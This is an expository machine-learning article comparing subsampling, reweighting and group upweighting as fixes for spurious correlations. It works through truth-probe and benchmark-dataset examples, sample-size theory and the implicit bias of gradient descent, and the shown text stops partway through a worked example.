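# Subsampling, reweighting and group upweighting as routes to balanced training sets

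## Unbalanced groups and the ways to even them out

Subsampling, reweighting and group upweighting are methods for correcting unbalanced training sets in which a label usually appears with a property that does not determine it. Machine-learning researchers call such a property a spurious attribute. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, can do well on average by detecting only the attribute, but it then fails on inputs where the usual pairing of attribute and label does not hold.

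*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from language. In a large collection of sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote, contradictory pairs contain negation words like "never" unusually often, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears. Its average accuracy stays high, but it fails on contradictions without negation.

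Subsampling discards some examples of the common combinations of label and attribute. Reweighting keeps every example but weights it in inverse proportion to how common its combination is. Group upweighting gives extra weight only to the rare combinations, by a factor the researcher chooses. How much the methods differ in practice depends a good deal on how much data there is and how closely the classifier fits it, although they look nearly interchangeable in theory.

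### A thousand statements

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input) to find out what information they carry. Suppose someone wants a truth probe for a language model and collects 1,000 statements, half of them true. "Paris is in France" is a true statement without a negation, and "Paris is not in Italy" is a true statement with one. The collection turns out like this:

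| | No negation | Negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| False | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A classifier that answers "false" when a statement contains a negation and "true" otherwise gets 900 of the 1,000 statements right, or 90%. The 100 it gets wrong are all the true statements with a negation and all the false statements without one.

Each cell of the table is a group: all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst,

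$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for input $x$ and $y$ is the correct label. For the negation rule it is 0%.

Real truth probes do run into trouble with negation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on simple geographic statements, using activations from two language models without any assistant training, OLMo 2 and Apertus, and then applied the probes to negated statements. They ranked them backwards. The sensitivity d′, which is zero at chance, came out at −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Yet probes fitted to the negated statements separated true from false without an error, so the information was present and the choice of training statements decided whether a probe found it. (The match with the table is loose, since that training set contained no negations at all.)

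It is debatable how much of this is due to the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier claim that probes fail to generalize across negation, and suggests that the language model matters more than the probe. Laubrock's results give this view some support. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of assistant training, the same procedure gave the correct sign in both models, at +0.69 and +3.05.

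When a dataset is easy to extend, researchers can even out its groups by adding examples instead of subsampling, reweighting or upweighting. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes generalize better when they are trained on statements together with their opposites. If the original statements are half true and half false, adding the negation of each one fills all four cells (true or false, negated or not) equally.

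### What ordinary training does with small groups

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label. Papers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. With $n$ examples, the average splits into groups:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_g \hat p_g\,L_g(f).$$

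Here $\hat p_g$ is the share of the examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. In the example the shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so failing on the exceptions adds little to the overall loss.

Whether a good probe finds the truth despite unbalanced groups depends on how clearly the activations encode it. Suppose they carry a noisy truth signal that gives the correct label for 85% of the statements in every group, while negation gives the correct label for 90% of the training set. A classifier that combines both cues for the best average accuracy still follows negation whenever they disagree, because odds of 9 to 1 outweigh odds of 85 to 15. Like the negation rule, it scores 90% on average and 0% on two groups. If the four groups were equally large, negation would carry no information about the label, so the classifier would follow the truth signal and score 85% in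 every group. Balancing would lower average accuracy by five points on data like the training set and raise accuracy on the worst group by 85 points.

A flexible classifier can also apply the negation rule to 900 statements and memorize the remaining 100, which gives a perfect training score but doesn't help on new exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this pattern in large image classifiers. Two common techniques limit memorization. L2 regularization adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the average loss, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting individual exceptions takes large parameter values, which the penalty discourages. Early stopping ends training before the classifier fits the training set perfectly,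 either after a small fixed number of passes through the data or when accuracy on held-out data is highest. Using worst-group accuracy to choose the stopping point requires group labels for the held-out data.

### Four ways to change the shares

All the balancing methods replace the shares $\hat p_g$ with something more even.

Subsampling does so by deletion. The researcher finds the smallest group, with $n_{\min}$ examples, and keeps a random $n_{\min}$ examples from every group, usually once, before training starts. Ordinary training on the remaining set $S$ then minimizes

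$$\frac{1}{4\,n_{\min}}\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

In the example, subsampling leaves 50 statements per group, or 200 of the 1,000. The negation rule then gets 100 of the 200 right, no better than guessing.

Reweighting keeps all 1,000 statements and multiplies each loss by the inverse of its group's frequency:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g(i)}}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

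where $g(i)$ is the group of example $i$. In this form, which Sagawa and colleagues use, a statement in a small group gets a weight of 20 and a statement in a large group a weight of about 2.2. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, write the weight as $n/(4n_g)$, with $n_g$ the size of the group, which gives 5 and about 0.56. Setting the large groups to 1 gives 9 and 1. The ratio is 9 each time, and without a penalty the choice of scale makes no difference to the best classifier. With an L2 penalty it does. The weights of 20 and 2.2 average 4 over the training set, against an average of 1 for 5 and 0.56, so the same $\lambda$ regularizes four times more weakly. Anyone comparing penalty strengths between papers has to check this.

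Reweighting is a form of importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines an input's weight as its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If the target distribution has four equal groups, the weights are 0.25/0.05 = 5 and 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, as above. The survey describes full weights as unbiased but unstable on small samples, and mentions a compromise of raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half would shrink the ratio between the two weights from 9 to 3, and a power of 0 gives ordinary training.

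Group upweighting makes the ratio a free choice. It multiplies the losses of the small groups by a factor $c$ and leaves the large groups alone:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{large groups}}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+c\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{small groups}}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big).$$

With $c=9$ this is reweighting at a different scale. Other values correct too little or too much, and the error can be measured by the negation rule's weighted accuracy, $900/(900+100c)$, which is 90% for $c=1$, 75% for $c=3$ and 50% for $c=9$. At $c=20$ it drops to 31%, and the opposite rule, which answers "true" whenever there is a negation, scores 69%. Too large a factor therefore creates a new spurious correlation in the other direction, at least in the weighted training set.

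*Just Train Twice* (2021) upweights examples by a chosen factor without group labels in the training set. The method trains an ordinary classifier briefly, collects the training examples that classifier gets wrong, and trains a final classifier on the training set with each of those examples repeated several times. On the 1,000 statements, a first classifier that had learned only the negation rule would get exactly the 100 exceptions wrong. The number of repetitions is tuned on held-out data, and a value of 1 is the same as ordinary training. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried values of 4, 5, 6, 20, 50 and 100 when they ran the method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

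Balanced resampling leaves both the data and the losses as they are and changes the draws. Most classifiers train on small random batches of examples. To fill a batch, balanced resampling picks a group at random, each with probability 1/4, and then picks an example from that group. A given example thus comes up with probability

$$q_i=\frac{1}{4\,n_{g(i)}},$$

which is 1 in 200 for a statement in a small group and 1 in 1,800 for a statement in a large one. A batch of 20 contains five statements from each group on average, where ordinary batches contain nine, one, one and nine. Over 1,000 draws each exception comes up five times on average and each other statement 0.56 times, the same numbers as the weights of Welfert and colleagues. In expectation, then, resampling and reweighting are the same method. A short run still differs, since after 1,000 draws the classifier has met only about 192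 of the 450 statements in each large group, along with nearly all of the exceptions.

### One name, several methods

The names for these methods vary between papers in ways that can mislead. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) notes this inconsistency and introduces another term, "subsetting", for subsampling. "Reweighting" is the most misleading term. In the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, it means balanced resampling without weighting the losses.

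| Procedure | Names in the papers |
|---|---|
| Discard examples until all groups (or classes) are equally small | "subsampling" (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues; Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), "subsetting" (LaBonte and colleagues), "downsampling" (Welfert and colleagues) |
| Multiply every loss by an inverse frequency | "reweighting" (Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), "upweighting" (Welfert and colleagues) |
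| Draw all groups (or classes) equally often | "reweighting" (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues), "upsampling" (LaBonte and colleagues), "upweighting" (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) |
| Give only the rare examples a larger factor | "upweighting" (LaBonte and colleagues, for classes), "upweighting" and "upsampling" (*Just Train Twice*) |

The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues is easy to misread. They define importance weighting as weighting the loss by inverse group frequencies, but implement it by sampling the groups equally, citing an earlier study that found sampling more effective.

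### Balancing classes is a different operation

All of these procedures also work on labels alone. Class balancing evens out the number of examples per label and ignores the spurious attribute. It requires less annotation because the labels already exist, whereas balancing groups requires someone to record the attribute for every training example.

Class balancing changes nothing in the table of 1,000 statements. Because 500 are true and 500 are false, class subsampling discards none of them, and weighting by inverse class frequency gives them all the same weight. The negation rule is therefore still 90% accurate.

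This matters for probes because common tools offer class balancing. In a typical case, *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) reports a probe for story elements that uses the "balanced" setting of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The setting computes weights from class frequencies, which here ranged from 0.28 for the most common class to 41.89 for the rarest. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a practice task has the right difficulty for a language model. For one set of mathematics tasks, the researchers downsampled to 2,340 positive and 2,340 negative examples. For software tasks, they had too few positives to discard any data, so they kept all 1,757 rows and weighted the classes in the loss. Neither adjustment would remove a link between the label and, say, the length of the task.

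### The four standard datasets

Much of the evidence on balancing comes from four public datasets. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the spurious attribute is the background. CelebA consists of celebrity faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions any of eight identity categories, such as "female" or "Muslim". MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing").

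LaBonte and colleagues give these training counts:

| Dataset | Label | Attribute value and count | Attribute value and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
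| CivilComments | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |

The Waterbirds row in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues swaps "waterbird" with "landbird" and "water" with "land", so the 56 waterbirds on land appear as landbirds on water. The counts above match the original description of the dataset.

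Of the four datasets, only Waterbirds closely resembles the 1,000 statements. About 98% of its birds on land are landbirds and 85% of its birds on water are waterbirds, so the background alone usually predicts the type of bird. CelebA has a single small group, blond men, and its non-blond faces divide almost evenly between women and men. In CivilComments, the attribute predicts the label only weakly, since 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain a negation. A method's average over the four datasets therefore combines results on rather different problems.

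The datasets also differ in class balance. MultiNLI has three equal classes, whereas the larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and nearly 8 to 1 in CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues noticed that the effect of class subsampling on a small group depends on which class the group belongs to. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 are kept and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 to match the waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and their share falls from 3.8% to 2.5%.

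The test sets have small groups too. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so if a classifier's true accuracy on that group is 85%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Retraining with new random seeds does not reduce this error, because the 180 photographs stay the same.

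## Statistical theory: how much data each approach costs

### With unlimited data

With unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting lead to the same classifier. Welfert and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Suppose there are $G$ groups, $\pi_g$ is the true share of group $g$, and $L_g(f)$ is the expected loss of classifier $f$ within it. Reweighting multiplies each loss by $1/(G\pi_g)$, so the expected loss is

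$$\sum_g \pi_g\cdot\frac{1}{G\,\pi_g}\,L_g(f)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g(f).$$

Subsampling gives each group a share of $1/G$ and each example a weight of 1, which gives the right-hand side. Both methods minimize the same function, so the same classifiers are best for both. The proof holds for any loss, data distribution and number of groups, and it still holds if the same penalty is added to both losses.

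Welfert and colleagues also calculate how much balancing helps when each group's features are normally distributed. In their model, the classifier is linear and minimizes the squared error, all four groups have the same covariance, and the label and the attribute shift the features in unrelated directions. Let $a$ be the label's shift and $b$ the attribute's shift, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. Either balancing method then has an error rate of $\Phi(-a/2)$ in every group, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The attribute's shift $b$ affects the error rate only under ordinary training, where its effect is large. With the group shares of the 1,000 statements, $a=2$ and $b=4$, their formulas give the balanced classifier 84% accuracy in every group. The ordinary classifier gets 97% in the large groups and 40% in the small ones, for an average of 92%.

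Any practical difference between reweighting and subsampling must therefore come from the limited number of examples or from the training procedure. For instance, the weights can lose their effect once a classifier fits its training set perfectly.

### Counting the examples

Subsampling keeps $G\,n_{\min}$ examples. Reweighting keeps all $n$, but unequal weights make an average noisier. The effective sample size expresses that noise as a number of examples.

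Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the balanced loss $\frac1G\sum_g L_g$ of one fixed classifier. Reweighting averages the losses within each group and then averages the $G$ results. If the individual losses have variance $\sigma^2$ in every group, the average for group $g$ has variance $\sigma^2/n_g$, and the final estimate has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G^2}\sum_g\frac{1}{n_g}.$$

A plain average over $m$ examples from a balanced set has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when $m$ is

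$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}.$$

This is a special case of a general formula, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, for examples with weights $w_i$. With $w_i=1/n_{g(i)}$, the weights sum to $G$ and their squares to $\sum_g 1/n_g$, which gives the formula above. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, divide the general formula by $n$ to get a share of the data. They describe it as a heuristic from importance sampling, which uses importance weights to estimate averages.

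Reweighting gives an effective sample size between 1 and $G$ times the $G\,n_{\min}$ examples that subsampling keeps. Each of the $G$ terms $1/n_g$ is at most $1/n_{\min}$, so their sum is at most $G/n_{\min}$ and the effective sample size is at least $G\,n_{\min}$. The sum is also larger than $1/n_{\min}$, so the effective sample size is below $G^2 n_{\min}$. The ratio is 1 when all groups are the same size, and it approaches $G$ when one group is much smaller than all the others.

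For the 1,000 statements, the sum is $2/450+2/50\approx 0.0444$ and the effective sample size is $16/0.0444=360$. The 800 statements that subsampling discards would thus add about 160 to the 200 that it keeps. The same calculation for the four standard datasets gives:

| Training set | Examples | Kept by subsampling | Share kept | Effective size under reweighting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
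| 1,000 statements | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 360 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 224 | 4.7% | 652 | 2.9 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 5,548 | 3.4% | 20,160 | 3.6 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 9,126 | 4.4% | 27,770 | 3.0 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 50,924 | 18.9% | 104,850 | 2.1 |

Subsampling CelebA to balance its groups discards 97% of the data, but reweighting achieves an effective sample size of only 20,160, or 12% of the dataset. The small number of blond men, 1,387, limits both methods. Doubling the number of non-blond faces, by adding 138,503, would raise reweighting's effective sample size to about 20,530, while adding 1,387 blond men would raise it to about 36,940.

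Welfert and colleagues derive rates that seem to favour reweighting much more strongly. For a linear classifier with $p$ features in their model, the squared distance between the fitted and ideal parameters shrinks like $p/n$ under reweighting and like $p/n_{\min}$ under subsampling. But if the group shares are fixed, $n_{\min}$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, so both expressions fall equally fast as $n$ grows. The rates also omit constant factors, such as the effect of unequal weights. In their own simulation, where the two small groups each made up 1/64 of the data, the methods converged at similar rates, although subsampling had a higher worst-group error when $n$ was very small. They suggest that a tighter analysis may be possible. With those group shares, the effective sample size under reweighting is 1.9 times the number of examples subsampling keeps.

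### The variance of an average is not the error of a classifier

The effective sample size can overstate the advantage of reweighting because it assumes that losses vary equally in all groups. In the example with normal features, the ordinary classifier is wrong 3% of the time in the large groups and 60% of the time in the small ones, so its errors vary far more in the small groups. For estimating its balanced error from the 1,000 statements, reweighting would be equivalent to having only about 1.1 times as many examples as subsampling, down from 1.8. Reweighting has no advantage for estimating accuracy within a small group, since both methods use the same 50 statements.

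The effective sample size under group weighting also doesn't depend on the number of features, because group weights depend only on the group sizes. The 1,000 statements have an effective sample size of 360 whether a probe uses ten activations or four thousand, although overfitting is a much greater danger with four thousand. In the setting that Maia Polo and Vicente study, weights do depend on the features, and the effective share of the data never rises as features are added. In their example with normal distributions, a difference of half a standard deviation between training and test means in each of ten features leaves an effective share of $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%.

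Training also differs from estimating an average because it uses the data to choose among classifiers, and the one that looks best on the training set has often been lucky. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, limit how large this effect can be. One of their bounds covers a choice from a finite set $H$ of classifiers, with losses between 0 and 1. It depends on the average squared weight, which for inverse-frequency weights is $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, and on the largest weight, which is $n/(G\,n_{\min})$. Treating the group shares as known and inserting both gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

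$$R(f)\le \hat R_w(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2A}{n_{\text{eff}}}}+\frac{2A}{3\,G\,n_{\min}},\qquad A=\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where $R$ is the balanced expected loss and $\hat R_w$ the weighted training loss. So the effective sample size does matter for a trained classifier, but it shares the bound with $G\,n_{\min}$, the number of examples that subsampling keeps.

When choosing among 1,000 classifiers, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the true error exceeds the weighted training error by at most 27 percentage points for the 1,000 reweighted statements. For the 200 subsampled statements, where all weights are 1, the margin is 35 points. Both margins are far too wide to predict a probe's accuracy. They are upper limits, so the smaller one does not prove that reweighting gives the better classifier.

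Cortes and colleagues studied the question because importance weighting sometimes fails in practice. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the training inputs are spread 0.3 times as widely as the test inputs, and the error stays close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. The weights in that example have no upper limit, so a few points far from the centre can outweigh all the rest. Group weights have a limit (5 for the 1,000 statements), but a very small group causes similar trouble. If one of four groups contains a single example, that example carries a quarter of the total weight, however many examples the other groups contain.

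### Why more majority data may not help

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) prove in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that, in the worst case, no method can get more out of the large groups than reweighting does. In their first theorem, each input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the training set has $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples of one class and $n_{\min}$ of the other, while both classes are equally common at test time. The only assumption about the classes is that their probability densities change gradually, with a slope of at most 1.

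The excess risk of a method is its expected test error minus the error of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is what the best method achieves on the hardest problem that satisfies the assumption. Chatterji and colleagues show that

$$\text{minimax excess risk}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}.$$

The number of majority examples does not appear in the bound because a classifier has to decide at each $x$ which class has the higher density. Unlimited majority examples would reveal the majority density exactly, but estimating the minority density still requires minority examples.

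The cube root comes from a set of problems constructed to be hard. Each problem divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ intervals, and within each interval a class's density is either flat or tilted slightly to the left or right. The limit on the slope keeps the change in density to at most $1/(4K)$. To learn the direction of a tilt, a method needs examples from that interval, and only about one in $K$ falls there. Each of those provides information proportional to the square of the change, which is of order $1/K^2$, so the average minority example provides information of order $1/K^3$ about a given tilt. If $K$ is close to the cube root of $n_{\min}$, all the minority examples together are not enough to tell left from right reliably. Every method then has to guess to some extent in every interval, which raises its error by an amount proportional to $1/K$, or $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$.

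A simple method achieves the same rate. It subsamples the larger class, divides the range into a number of bins proportional to $n_{\min}^{1/3}$, and predicts the more common label in each bin. Chatterji and colleagues show that its excess risk is at most $C/n_{\min}^{1/3}$ for some constant $C$, and therefore call subsampling optimal.

This optimality holds only up to a constant factor, because the upper and lower bounds agree only to that precision. The theorem therefore can't rule out the advantage of reweighting in effective sample size, which is also a constant factor. With two groups that factor is at most 2, and under a cube-root rate, doubling the data lowers the excess risk by about 21%. The lower bound is also little guide to the error in a particular case, since for 50 minority examples it is only 0.05 percentage points. The theorem is useful for the rate it gives. On the hardest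 problems, halving the excess risk takes about eight times as many minority examples, and no amount of majority data can replace them.

### Overlap between groups

Majority data can be more useful if the groups resemble each other. Chatterji and colleagues' second theorem concerns two groups with different distributions of inputs, in which a given input has the same probability of each label whichever group it comes from. They define the overlap $\tau$ as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two input distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups assign to any one set of inputs). It is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. For problems with an overlap of at least $\tau$, the minimax excess risk is at least

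$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

With 100 minority and 900 majority examples, the expression in the large brackets is 200 for no overlap, 240 for an overlap of 0.05, 600 for 0.5 and 1,000 for complete overlap. Majority examples start to matter once the overlap is comparable to $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, here about 0.11.

If the groups do not overlap, for example if all majority inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and all minority inputs between 0.5 and 1, even an unlimited number of majority examples would give very little information about the right labels above 0.5. If the overlap is large, the guarantee for subsampling remains at $C/n_{\min}^{1/3}$ while the lower bound falls, so a method that uses all the data might do considerably better.

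Chatterji and colleagues think that real datasets are unlikely to have enough overlap for this, but they did not measure it. The amount of overlap also depends on which features the classifier receives. Photographs of birds on land and on water hardly overlap as images, but they would overlap much more in the features of a network that ignored the background.

### An experiment with cats and dogs

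To see whether neural networks follow the same pattern, Chatterji and colleagues used the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small labelled photographs. They began with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, set aside a fifth for validation, and tested on 1,000 of each. Then they added only dogs, only cats, or both in the original ratio of 5 to 1. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with a weighted loss and early stopping, using five random seeds.

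Adding dogs alone raised test accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding cats alone raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both was less than two points better than adding only dogs. The trends were similar with three other losses designed for unbalanced data, including group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

The results fit the theorem, but they are also consistent with much simpler reasoning about effective sample size. The initial training set of 2,000 cats and 400 dogs has an effective sample size of 1,333. Adding 2,000 cats would raise it to 1,455, while adding 2,000 dogs would raise it to 4,364. The experiment supports the claim that the minority count is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the theorem's worst case describes photographs. It also doesn't test subsampling, because all the networks trained on the full unbalanced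 sets. The imbalance was between classes, so the experiment doesn't show how networks respond to extra data when the problem is a spurious attribute.

### What a method can gain from known structure

The lower bound applies to methods that assume nothing about the data except that densities or label probabilities change gradually. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a method that uses more information about the problem's structure could do better. Suppose a researcher knows that the features of all four groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, as in the model of Welfert and colleagues. The 900 statements in the large groups then help to estimate that matrix, which the best linear classifier depends on. They can't fully replace the exceptions, because truth and negation always change together in the large groups, so the researcher can't tell from those groups which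 of the two caused a difference in the features.

Restricting the type of classifier also improves the rate. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, study classifiers of limited complexity that minimize a class-balanced loss, when the rare class has probability $p$ and thus about $np$ examples. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, they show that the excess risk is at most of order

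$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{np}},$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of classifiers. Under an additional condition on the loss, the rate improves to $1/(np)$. Halving this bound takes four times as many minority examples in the general case and twice as many under the extra condition, compared with eight times for the cube root. Earlier bounds were of order $1/(p\sqrt n)$, which is useless for very rare classes. With 10,000 examples and $p=0.01$, it equals 1, whereas $1/\sqrt{np}$ equals 0.1.

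The result still depends on the minority count, and the faster rate has drawbacks. Excess risk here is the gap between a classifier's risk and that of the best classifier of the same type, so a linear probe can have a small excess risk and still be poor if no linear classifier separates true from false statements well. For linear classifiers, $v$ also grows with the number of features. A probe with 4,000 activations and 50 examples of the rare class has a $v/(np)$ far above 1, so the bound provides no guarantee.

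## Theory of perfectly fitted training sets: when weights stop mattering

A probe that takes 4,096 activations as input has about four coefficients for each of the 1,000 statements, so it can usually label all of them correctly, including the 100 exceptions to the negation rule. Once it does, further training without a penalty gradually removes the effect of any example weights, and reweighting ends at the same classifier as ordinary training. Subsampling and a few less common loss functions avoid this problem.

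### Why the probe can fit every statement

Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the activations for one statement, and let $y$ list the labels as 1 or −1. A probe with coefficients $\theta$ makes no errors if $X\theta=y$, which is a system of 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, one solution is

$$\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this solution to explain why data with far more features than examples are separable with high probability, meaning a linear classifier can label every example correctly. The formula works for any labels, even random ones, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the activations encode truth. It can fail if the activations vary in fewer than 1,000 dimensions, or if two statements with opposite labels produce the same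 activations.

Far fewer features are often enough. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) consider large datasets with two normally distributed classes, which become separable almost surely once the ratio of features to examples passes a threshold of at most one half. In their simulation with 100 examples, the training error reached zero at about 45 features. On that basis, 500 activations would be enough to separate the 1,000 statements.

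*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when features outnumber examples, infinitely many directions of $\theta$ fit the training set. Only some of them work well on new data, so the result depends on which one the training procedure approaches.

### Where unregularized training ends

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, minimizes the sum of $\ln(1+e^{-m_i})$, where $m_i=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ is the margin of example $i$. The margin is positive if the probe classifies the example correctly, and its size is the example's distance from the decision boundary multiplied by the length of $\theta$.

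On separable data this loss has no minimum. Multiplying an error-free $\theta$ by a large constant lowers the loss without changing any predicted label, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with a small enough step size therefore makes the norm of $\theta$ and all margins grow without limit as the loss approaches zero.

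As $\theta$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine its direction. For large margins the logistic loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and each example changes $\theta$ in proportion to this loss. An example 0.1 farther from the boundary than the nearest one has $e^{-1}$, or 37%, as much influence when $\theta$ has length 10, and $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, when it has length 100. Eventually only the nearest examples, known as support vectors, contribute to $\theta$, and its direction becomes a combination of theirs with nonnegative coefficients.

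That condition identifies the maximum-margin classifier, the error-free linear classifier that lies farthest from its nearest training examples. It is the solution of

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{for all } i.$$

Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps

$$\theta(t)=\hat\theta\,\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $\theta$ thus converges to that of $\hat\theta$, though very slowly, since $\ln t$ only doubles when the number of steps is squared.

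The result applies to plain gradient descent. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which many people use to train probes, can end at a different classifier. If a constant feature supplies the intercept, gradient descent favors a small intercept just as it favors small values for the other coefficients. The limit therefore differs slightly from the classifier found by a standard support vector machine, the usual tool for finding maximum-margin classifiers.

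Weights don't change the classifier that training converges to. For whole-number weights, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, observe that giving an example a weight of 9 is the same as including it nine times. The copies lie at the same point as the original, so they don't change the maximum-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that the result holds for any positive weights within fixed bounds.

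An L2 penalty that shrinks towards zero leads to the same place, as Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, had shown earlier for the unweighted loss. Their proof compares two error-free classifiers of length 1 whose nearest examples lie at distances $d_1>d_2$. Let $W$ be the sum of the weights and $w_{\min}$ the smallest weight. If both classifiers are stretched to length $R$, the exponential loss of the first is at most $We^{-Rd_1}$ and that of the second is at least $w_{\min}e^{-Rd_2}$. The classifier with the larger margin is therefore certain to have the lower loss once

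$$R>\frac{\ln(W/w_{\min})}{d_1-d_2}.$$

With equal weights on the 1,000 statements, the numerator is $\ln 1{,}000=6.9$. With weights of 9 for the exceptions and 1 for the rest, it is $\ln 1{,}800=7.5$, so the weights barely delay the point at which the solution with the larger margin has the lower loss.

### A weight shifts the margin by a fixed amount

The reason fits in one line of algebra:

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

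Multiplying an exponential loss by $w$ is equivalent to subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. A weight of 9 subtracts about 2.2, which is large if typical margins are around 3 and negligible if they are around 300. In the formula of Soudry and colleagues, this correction goes into the bounded remainder $\rho(t)$, which the growing term $\hat\theta\ln t$ eventually far exceeds.

A minimal example shows how this moves the boundary. Take one feature and two examples, a rare one at $+1$ with weight 9 and a common one at $-1$ with weight 1. With coefficient $k$ and intercept $b$, the exponential loss is

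$$9e^{-(k+b)}+e^{-(k-b)}.$$

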